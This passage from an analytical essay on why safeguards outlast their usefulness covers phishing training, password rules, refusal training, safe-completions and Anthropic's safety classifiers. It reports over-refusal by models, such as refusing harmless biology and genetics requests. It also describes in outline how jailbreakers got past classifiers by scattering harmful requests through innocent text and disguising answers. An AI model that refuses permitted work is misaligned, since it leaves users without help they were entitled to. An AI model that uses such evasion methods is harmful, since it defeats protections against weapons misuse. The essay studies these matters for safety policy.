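| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The value of the 1.7-point reduction depends on what a click leads to. Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of the control group and 12% of trained staff clicked, so if each click does separate damage, training prevents roughly an eighth of it. But training barely helps if one click is enough to let an attacker in. If an attacker emailed 20 people who each decided independently, at least one would click 95% of the time without training and 92% of the time with it.

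Staff also had to take a general security course every year, and those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long ago. This is weaker evidence than the trial because nobody was exempt from the course, and the two groups would also perform alike if its benefit lasted. Ho and colleagues consider a lasting benefit unlikely, since earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within months.

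One reason for the poor results is that most staff paid little attention to the training. Depending on the group, they closed the lesson immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, and they completed only 24% of lessons overall. Those who completed a question-and-answer lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who were given one but did not finish it. However, people who finish optional training may simply be more careful. Ho and colleagues reply that, if so, those who completed the reading pages should also have done better, and they did not. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because answering every question takes more commitment than scrolling to the bottom of a page and clicking a button.

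Laboratory studies have mostly found that training helps people recognise phishing, and in a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But people may pay more attention in a laboratory than they would at work, and organisations that train more may be better run in other ways. Two earlier randomised trials in real workplaces found no benefit, and in the larger one, with 14,000 employees, trained staff did worse than the control group. A later trial by some of the same researchers found a small improvement, but emails that only warned staff of consequences worked just as well.

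A better argument for training is that it may make staff quicker to report suspicious emails, so that the security team can protect everybody else. Ho and colleagues did not measure this. They suggest that question-and-answer lessons could help more people if staff finished them, or that live instructors might do better but would cost more. Making training compulsory may not solve the problem, as people can complete a course without taking much in. Ho and colleagues think an organisation with a limited budget should probably invest in technical measures instead, such as hardware login keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website.

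Organisations may not be free to make that choice. Ho and colleagues note that many of them train staff to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines, and cite US health-privacy rules and the law on federal agencies' information security. The US health department also recommends annual training and monthly fake phishing emails for medium and large healthcare organisations. A hospital can stop following this recommendation, but its managers may find that hard to defend after a breach. The trial does not show how organisations respond to such findings, so it provides evidence that a safeguard is weak, but not about how long organisations keep it.

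### Why no observation can show that a safeguard is unnecessary

Herley, who also co-wrote the study of password rules at 75 websites, offers a logical explanation for why safeguards pile up (*Unfalsifiability of security claims*, 2016). The argument starts from the fact that we can observe a system being broken into but can never observe that it will stay safe. Ten years without a break-in may only mean that the attack has not happened yet.

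One successful attack on someone who uses a safeguard disproves the claim that it is sufficient to keep its users safe. To disprove the claim that a safeguard is necessary, we would have to find a secure system that lacks it, and we can never establish that a system is secure. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe. New attacks can therefore always justify another safeguard, but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary.

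The more modest claim that a safeguard improves security can be just as hard to refute. If people with the safeguard fare no better than people without it, its supporters can say that it matters only when the main defence fails, or that attackers have not yet tried the attack it is meant to stop. The harm may also be too rare to measure. Suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year and a safeguard halves the risk. Even with ten million users in each group, we would expect ten victims a year without the safeguard and five with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

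Herley's way out is to state in advance what the safeguard should change and under what conditions.

| Claim | What would refute it | Can we observe that? |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is sufficient | A successful attack despite it | Yes |
| The safeguard is necessary | A system that is secure without it | No |
| The safeguard improves security in some way | Nothing specific | No |
| The safeguard reduces a stated harm under stated conditions | No difference in that harm | Yes |

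The hospital trial tested a claim of the last kind. It had a specified condition (an employee receives a phishing email), a specified outcome (a click) and a control group. It measured a benefit, but it could have found none, as earlier trials did. Herley's argument therefore does not apply to the claim that training reduces clicks, but it still applies to the claim that a hospital needs training to be secure. Clicks are a proxy for break-ins, which are too rare for a trial like this to count, and a supporter can always say that training might stop the one email that would have led to a break-in.

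In practice, though, organisations can justify dropping a safeguard by showing that its drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits, without proving that it is unnecessary. Researchers did this for password expiry by testing the reasoning behind it, for example by checking whether an old password helps an attacker guess the new one. NIST and the BSI changed their minds because of such evidence, and many German companies followed. Herley is right that evidence against a safeguard is harder to find than evidence for adding one, but this can't explain why so many organisations kept expiry after the authorities had accepted the evidence.

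### Who takes the blame for removing a rule

Apthorpe and colleagues doubt that costs explain the persistence of password expiry, since dropping it would save users time and leave IT staff with fewer forgotten passwords to reset. They suspect that expert knowledge spreads slowly. But the person who decides may not benefit from what the organisation saves. If 5,000 employees spend five minutes on each of four password changes a year, the total is about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's full-time job. Yet each employee loses only 20 minutes, and the total doesn't appear in anyone's budget. A manager who abolishes the rule gets little credit for the time saved, and may be blamed if someone later breaks in with an old password.

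Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in Security*, makes a similar argument from experience as head of security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. It is easier to decide to add a safeguard than to remove one, and Dekker expects the problem to grow as European rules make executives personally liable for culpable security failures. This complicates the cost model used for patching, in which a penalty pushes a firm towards the right decision. If managers can't tell which safeguards work, fear of a penalty may lead them to keep all of them. Dekker's lecture offers no measurements, and only four of the German respondents mentioned their chief executive or internal policy, so there is still little evidence that blame keeps old safeguards in place.

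The same problem occurs outside computing. *Safety Clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) defines clutter as procedures, paperwork and other activities that are carried out in the name of safety but do not make the actual work safer. Clutter builds up when organisations duplicate checks, apply a rule for one dangerous task to many harmless ones, or prescribe more detail than a job needs. As with passwords, adding a procedure is easier than arguing for removing one.

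One remedy that follows from Herley's argument is to write down, when introducing a safeguard, what it should achieve, how to measure this and which result would lead to its removal. Whoever later removes it is then following a plan and does not have to defend a cut in security. The same approach might help with AI developers' published safety commitments, which can be hard to drop for similar reasons.

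Standards bodies can also make organisations justify keeping a safeguard rather than dropping it. While NIST said only that organisations "should not" require regular password changes, an auditor could treat expiry as harmless extra caution. Under the 2025 wording, a company that claims to follow NIST's guidelines breaks them by keeping the rule. This gives a security department a much better argument for reassuring a chief executive who is nervous about dropping it, although contracts and industry standards that demand regular changes will still need rewriting one by one.

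## Refusal training in language models

An AI developer can change how its next model refuses requests without asking anyone, whereas a company that wants to drop a password rule may have to persuade auditors and customers first. OpenAI made such a change in August 2025, when it replaced refusal training. That method had a known weakness but still prevented some harm, unlike MD5 password storage, which is useless as protection. OpenAI also went on selling its older models for more than a year, much as some websites kept using old versions of Apache.

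### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, but this doesn't teach it to refuse requests. Refusal training comes later, usually in two stages. In the first, developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with full answers. In the second, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, giving correct refusals high scores. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

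Harmful requests often contain words like "shoot" or "blow up", so refusal training can teach a model to refuse based on those words instead of what the request means. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a small model that declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to stock phrases in the training examples. A typical refusal opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. They trained copies of the same models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only which parts of the refusals they kept. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model, on two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous and two sets of harmful ones.

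| Refusals in the training examples | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 39–41% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 44–48% | 2–3% |
| Reason only | 60–71% | 2–6% |

Without the stock phrase, the model answered many more of the harmless questions and only slightly more of the harmful ones. Moving the phrase from the start of the refusal to the end also helped. One explanation is that the same opening words follow every harmful example, so the model learns to produce them whenever a request looks similar. The experiments used small models and little training data, so the effect in a large commercial model could be quite different.

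### Requests that may be innocent or harmful

Better examples can teach a model that balloons are harmless, but some requests really are ambiguous. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same technical question about fireworks and ten of them want to hurt someone. The model can't tell the ten from the rest, so a full answer helps all ten and a refusal fails the other 990. A general answer that explains the safety rules and leaves out the working details would help most of the 990 somewhat and the ten little, but training a model only to comply or refuse doesn't teach it to answer this way.

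*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused a slightly more sinister-sounding request for the same information. The response depended on what the user seemed to intend, although the danger lay in what the answer contained. Such requests are called dual-use and are especially common in biology and computer security.

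### How safe-completions work

OpenAI introduced safe-completions, its replacement for refusal training, with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The training still has two stages. In the first, OpenAI attaches the written safety policy for a request's topic and has a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers) consult the policy and reply. A second model removes unsafe replies. The new model then trains on the remaining replies and the reasoning behind them, without the policy attached, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. It can give a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer.

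In the second stage, two graders score each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is

r = h × s

An answer can score high for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Made-up scores for an ambiguous request illustrate this.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
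| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the graders' scores matters because adding them would give full dangerous detail a score of 1.0, nearly as much as a bare refusal. OpenAI describes the aim as being as helpful as possible while keeping strictly to the safety policy, but the last row shows that a minor violation can raise the score if it makes the answer helpful enough. Whether that happens in practice depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline answers.

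OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old version required the model to refuse any request that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work. The model should still refuse a user who states an intent to hurt people, even if the information is harmless.

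### What the comparisons found

OpenAI compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, which gives better evidence about the method. It also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which gives better evidence about what users got, although those two models also differed in design, data and general ability.

Automatic graders marked answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts taken from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on dual-use requests and made little difference elsewhere, apart from a small decline in safety on malicious requests about illegal activity. So much of GPT-5's lead on malicious requests probably came from other improvements.

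Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These are shares of the unsafe answers only, so they don't measure how often either model gave one.

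OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models. The new method raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4, but this partly reflects how the responses were scored. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding safety education to its refusals.

The faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 had more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version handled requests about illegal activity better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual-exploitation failures low in severity. The two models scored about the same on a test of known jailbreaks, so the new training seems to have helped more with ambiguous requests than with deliberate attacks.

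### What developers have done since

OpenAI has kept the approach. It evaluated GPT-5.6 under the heading "disallowed content", using a measure called "not_unsafe". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the heading "safe completions", and its main measure is the "safe completion rate". The new measure also covers the model's actions, but the definitions are otherwise nearly the same, so this is mostly a change of name. A more useful addition is a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra scores higher than its predecessors on both. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more often for users it has flagged as high-risk. This brings back some judgement of the person asking, but bases it on more than the wording of one request.

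Anthropic was moving the same way before GPT-5 came out. Its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI's paper cites, described preferring answers that follow the policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive refusals, describes a growing body of research on getting models to offer explanations and safer alternatives. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer standard refusals than their predecessors, although a newer model from the Chinese Qwen family gave more.

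Biology is an exception to this trend. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated germs. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To see whether models refused the right prompts, the researchers used Youden's J, which here amounts to

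J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses every prompt or none scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, evidently because it refused more of the harmless prompts while being no better at identifying the high-risk ones.

Almost all the refusals from Anthropic's models cited the same policy reason, and Weidener and colleagues suspect that these refusals came from the service around the model rather than the model itself. A separate classifier could be responsible, in which case better refusal training would not help. The score also counts refusal as the right response to a high-risk prompt, though a scientist might ask such a question while developing a treatment. Nine of the 18 leading models hedged but still gave some help with these prompts,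 which is roughly what safe-completions are meant to do.

### Why OpenAI replaced a weak safeguard

In 2023, researchers published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts for detecting needless refusals. OpenAI took about two years from then to release models with a different method. It may have known of the problem earlier, since users notice at once when a harmless question is refused and can complain or switch to a competitor. Weidener and colleagues observe that developers now compete openly on low rates of needless refusal. Florencio and Herley's password study fits this pattern, since websites that had to compete for users demanded less of them.

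A harmful answer is less visible to the developer because the user who wanted it won't complain and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. On this account, OpenAI changed its method because the old one irritated paying customers, and the safety gains were a side effect.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. OpenAI has published no figures on customers lost to refusals, and its paper gives a technical reason: a yes-or-no rule suited early models such as the 2023 GPT-4, whereas newer reasoning models can handle finer distinctions. This explanation is also plausible, because the new training relies on a model that can reason about a written policy. OpenAI had also tried to balance helpfulness and safety in GPT-4, using Rule-Based Rewards. Safe-completions improved both, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have accepted a safer method that users liked less. The biology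 refusals suggest that developers do sometimes accept such a method when they consider the danger great enough.

### Whether a weak layer is worth keeping

Developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from giving harmful answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. The report suggests combining several imperfect safeguards, such as a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs. This raises the question of how much refusal training adds when a developer also has good filters.

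Suppose refusal training stops 70% of harmful attempts and a classifier stops 90%. If they fail independently, the share that gets past both is

0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

If a classifier alone lets through 10% of attempts, and refusal training, the weaker layer, stops seven of every ten of those, 3% get through both. But if every attempt that beats the classifier also beats the refusal training, 10% still get through and the refusal training adds nothing. In general, the share that gets through both is 0.10 × q, where q is the chance that an attempt that beats the classifier also beats the refusal training.

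| q | Attempts that succeed | At least one success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 3% | 46% |
| 60% | 6% | 71% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 10% | 88% |

The last column assumes that each attempt is independent. Under that assumption, even the best of these combinations fails almost half the time against someone persistent, so a developer would also need to detect repeated attempts and block the account.

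We can't infer much about q from refusal training's 70% success rate alone. Both layers process the same conversation, and a developer may train both on similar attacks, so some overlap is likely. To measure q, a developer would test the refusal training only on attempts that had already beaten the classifier. OpenAI publishes jailbreak results for Astra without its classifiers, and notes that these results measure one layer of several. Such results are useful for judging the model, but they don't measure how much it contributes to the whole system.

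A weak layer also refuses some harmless requests. If 100 of a million requests are harmful and the two layers fail independently, adding refusal training to the classifier cuts the harmful answers from ten to three. If it also turns away 0.5% of the harmless requests, about 5,000 people are refused needlessly to stop seven harmful answers. That may be justified when the answers would help someone make biological weapons, but not when they would only be mildly rude. Safe-completions reduce the harm from these refusals, because many of the 5,000 would get a partial answer.

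### Old models still on sale

OpenAI put safe-completions into all of its GPT-5 models, but other companies still build its older models into their products through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets one program use another. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retirements, describes models that no longer receive updates as "legacy". These legacy models are the closest equivalent in AI to the old hospital systems that nobody dared to restart.

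The table counts from the release of GPT-5, when OpenAI knew of the weakness and was selling a replacement. The dates come from that list and from a newer schedule that OpenAI published.

| Older model | API shutdown | Days after GPT-5's release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 (June 2023 version), o1, o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 442 |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-4o (late 2024 versions), GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 525 |

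The superseded safeguards therefore stay in service for 14 to 17 months after they are replaced. Some customers may keep them longer, because OpenAI says it can sometimes provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT sooner, on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model release notes*. That was 190 days after GPT-5 was released.

Safety training does not seem to determine these dates. The original GPT-5 shuts down on the same day as o3, and GPT-4o shuts down five weeks later. OpenAI's stated reasons for earlier retirements were declining use, reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model. It normally gives at least six months' notice so that customers can test a replacement, but may give less if safety requires it. OpenAI announced o3's retirement 308 days after releasing GPT-5, so the 183-day notice period explains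 only part of the delay.

Customers have good reasons to want time before an old model is retired, since its replacement can break products that worked with it. Some are also attached to a particular model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a campaign by users to save GPT-4o, which one critic thought unsafe because it was so good at pleasing them. Paying users may have helped end needless refusals sooner, but they can also keep an old model in service.

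How much this matters depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo has too little knowledge to help much with the worst crimes, and GPT-4o's safety results were better than its successor's in some categories. OpenAI's o3 is more worrying because it outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, in a test that Weidener and colleagues cite, and graders often rated its unsafe answers about biology harmful. OpenAI may run other safeguards around o3, but the model itself was trained using the approach that the company replaced in 2025.

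### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI can switch o3 off, but when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download and keep a copy. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall existing copies or guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. The remediation lag for these models therefore has no upper limit, and products built on downloaded copies inherit the models' flaws.

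As with Apache, each owner decides whether to install a fix, but the incentives are worse. A company that leaves its web server unpatched at least risks a breach of its own. Honest users of a model, who are not the main danger, may well update. Someone who wants harmful answers would keep the old copy even if updating took no effort, because a better safeguard would make those answers harder to get.

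Layered defence is also weaker for models whose weights can be downloaded, because a classifier on the developer's servers protects only people who use those servers. Refusal training comes with the weights, so it may be the only safeguard in a downloaded copy, and users can remove it far more easily than from a model the developer hosts.

This makes it more important to get the safeguards right before release. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. The report cites research in which this was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though the model can also lose some useful knowledge.

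## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A safeguard classifier is separate from the model it guards, so staff can retrain it without changing the main model. This should make it easier to keep up to date than a hospital's servers. Noticing that it needs an update is harder, because attackers who get past it have no reason to report that they did. The classifiers with a public record still stop many attacks, so the evidence on them concerns known weaknesses in useful safeguards rather than safeguards that people know to be useless.

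### How a classifier works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail, starting with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its staff first write a "constitution", a list of rules about what to block and what to allow. For example, the rules on chemical weapons block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes example prompts and answers for each rule. Software translates and rewords the examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques. Finally, the team trains a language model on these examples and ordinary harmless requests, so that it learns to tell harmful text from harmless text.

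The first design used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read the answer as the main model wrote it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If pₜ is the estimate after t tokens and c is a threshold set by the developer, the system cuts the answer off as soon as

pₜ > c

Suppose the threshold c is 0.5 and the classifier's estimates of the probability of harm are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.65 for the first three tokens. The answer stops at the third token. A developer can always catch more attacks by lowering c, but this also blocks more harmless requests and annoys more users.

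### Catch rates and costs

Anthropic tested a strict prototype by inviting 405 people to a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. Anthropic later wrote that a bounty programme for this first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

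The prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions, so Sharma and colleagues also built a lighter one. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

Attackers then found ways round the two classifiers. Some scattered parts of a harmful request through innocent text, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the prompt. These tricks also made the model perform worse. In one test, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another. But a better disguise might reduce performance less, so Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together.

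That took more computation, and the next two versions reduced it by giving most traffic a simpler check. The final version starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a slower classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four systems. In that comparison, a serious flaw means an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

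| System | Serious flaws | Test queries | Flaws per million queries | Real requests refused | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. If the old pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the first paper, the newest system adds less than 1%. The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the old pair in this table to 0.05% for the newest system. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, which makes the drop look larger.

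The evidence for better protection is weaker. If the newest system were no better than the old pair and flaws turned up at random, a gap this wide would still appear about 15% of the time. Flaws per query can't be converted into a catch rate, so these papers don't show whether the catch rate has risen above 95%.

### What other developers do

OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines those that are. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack instead. An innocent-sounding biology question is probably less likely to get past a topic filter, but the filter also sends harmless questions, such as students' biology homework, to the second stage, and it could miss a request that hides its subject completely.

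Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests (*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, 2026). That figure means little unless we know how hard the requests were to recognise. Anthropic's 95% was measured against jailbreaks, which are much harder to refuse than plain requests.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison by the testing organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between subjects, and that testers could break some quickly and cheaply. An attacker who fails with one model can try another. This weakens the case for any one developer to spend heavily on maintaining its safeguards, since much of the benefit disappears if a competitor with a similar model doesn't do the same.

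### Fable 5 and the cost to users

Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet its own safety policy and switched them on in May 2025, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026). It could no longer make a strong case that its models couldn't help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not established that they could. The evidence was still ambiguous in February 2026.

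Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, came with much broader classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at first because refining the classifier before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions.

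Some of those interventions were mistakes. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to help rewrite a genetics program in another programming language. Fable immediately rejected the request and offered Opus 4.8 instead. Patro had already used Opus models for similar jobs, so with this fallback Patro lost only whatever Fable would have done better.

Users can complain only about blocks they can see. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash against another Fable safeguard, which weakened answers to some AI-research requests without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic. The biology and cybersecurity fallbacks affected more people, but users could see them.

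Anthropic seems to have responded to the complaints. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, it announced that it had rewritten the biology rules, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The announcement gives no catch rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

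Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a further loosening, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software flaws, though still not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to cut false alarms. On a test of computer use, it scored Fable zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, so each unnecessary block lowered a score that Anthropic publishes to attract customers.

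People with a professional need can apply for an exemption. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It is available to vetted security specialists and life scientists, so far only at US organisations. Exemptions are a sensible answer to dual-use work, but they may also help keep an overly broad rule in place, because the scientists with the best arguments against the rule are the most likely to get an exemption and then have less reason to argue.

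### How a decaying classifier can pass its tests

Suppose a developer tries 100 attacks on its classifier and it catches all of them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

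| Attacks tried, all caught | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genetic sequences, notes that when a test produces no false alarms among 100 harmless sequences, the true rate could still be as high as 2.95%. A miss rate of 3% matters for attacks because someone who could make independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 tries.

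A small test is also poor at detecting change. If the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the classifier lets through four times as many attacks, yet it still has a 13% chance of catching all 100 attacks in the next test. If it catches 98 or 99, testers could easily attribute the misses to chance.

Adding more attacks solves this problem, but only if they resemble what attackers are doing now. Say the classifier misses 0.5% of familiar attacks. A fifth of attackers then switch to a new method that works half the time. The true miss rate becomes

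0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.4%

A test made of old attacks would still give 0.5%, and adding a million more old attacks would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Retraining can make this worse if the test attacks end up in the training data, since the classifier then scores well because it was trained on those attacks.

Anthropic's own results show that what testing finds depends heavily on who does it. The attacks behind the 95% figure were new to the classifier, but testers still found two families of attack that got round it. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

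FAR.AI estimates what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each model. Where its search finds none, it sensibly gives a minimum cost instead of calling the model secure.

### Finding weaknesses and fixing them

To notice when a classifier is becoming less effective, a developer has to keep paying people to invent new attacks and hold the best ones out of the training data. Bounties get more people looking for flaws, though someone who finds one may prefer to use or sell it. Monitoring real traffic can reveal users who probe the system repeatedly. A developer can also run a new classifier on the same traffic as the old one to see what the old one let through. Anthropic ran a trial of this sort in December 2025, measuring how often its newest system flagged live requests.

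Monitoring usually means keeping customers' conversations, which some businesses cannot accept. In response to their complaints, Anthropic is introducing a system in which the customer stores the data and normally does any human review.

Once somebody finds a flaw, the repair can be quick. Staff can describe the new technique to a language model, have it write many variations, and retrain the classifier on them. They then have to check that the new version doesn't block too many harmless requests, which is often harder.

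The example with the clearest dates concerns cybersecurity. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

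The repair took 18 days from the government's order. Anthropic does not say when it first heard of the bypass, so the time between learning of it and fixing it may have been longer. The 99% figure measures success only against one known technique, not against future ones.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor, since every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was more critical of how soon the restriction had failed. Anthropic still accepted more false alarms in routine coding to block a bypass it thought nearly harmless. A company that can't sell its best model until it satisfies the government has an unusually strong reason to do that, so the 18 days show what is technically possible more than what is normal.

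Anthropic has promised to start deploying defences immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. But no developer appears to publish how long it usually takes to turn a private report into a working fix. The same interval was missing from the public records of exploited software flaws.

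Anthropic's classifiers have changed much faster than password rules or hospital servers. But both of the quick changes to Fable followed obvious pressure on the company, from paying users in one case and the government in the other. A falling catch rate creates no such pressure, since nobody complains about getting a harmful answer. Successful blocks are almost as hard to see from outside. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) was a rare exception, covering several cases in September 2026, though account bans or the model's own refusals can also stop such attempts. A neglected classifier will therefore most likely annoy fewer people each year and also catch less.

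### Whether a developer would retire a classifier

Changing a classifier takes more people than the technical work alone would require. According to an Anthropic employee who led the 2026 revision of its safety policy, engineers fit the classifier into the company's systems and keep it fast and cheap to run. Other staff handle complaints and decide who gets an exemption, and cloud companies that sell access to Claude have to run the same checks. These groups have different managers and priorities, much like the teams that patched the Australian health agency's servers. By the employee's account, they cooperated because of a public commitment to resist jailbreaks, and might otherwise have let the matter drop.

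Publishing reports also helped by discouraging changes that increased risk, without ruling them out. When staff considered a looser classifier or a new exemption, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the company's public safeguards report. This account comes from one insider, who helped design the arrangement, but the mechanism is believable, and the same person doubted whether the classifiers had been worth all the effort.

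Having to explain a change could also discourage staff from retiring a classifier that no longer does any good, since keeping it requires no explanation. Herley's argument about unfalsifiable claims implies that staff could never prove that nobody needed the classifier. A reader of the report might see only that the company had removed a protection against biological weapons.

When Anthropic loosened the Fable safeguards, it showed that it will publicly defend a change that benefits users. But as classifiers improve, there is less to gain from retiring one. A system that adds 1% to computing costs and blocks one request in 2,000 bothers hardly anyone, so few people would push to remove it. Such classifiers are therefore more likely to stay in use after they stop being useful, although they also do less harm when that happens. The main danger is that managers count a useless classifier as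 protection and release a more capable model because of it.

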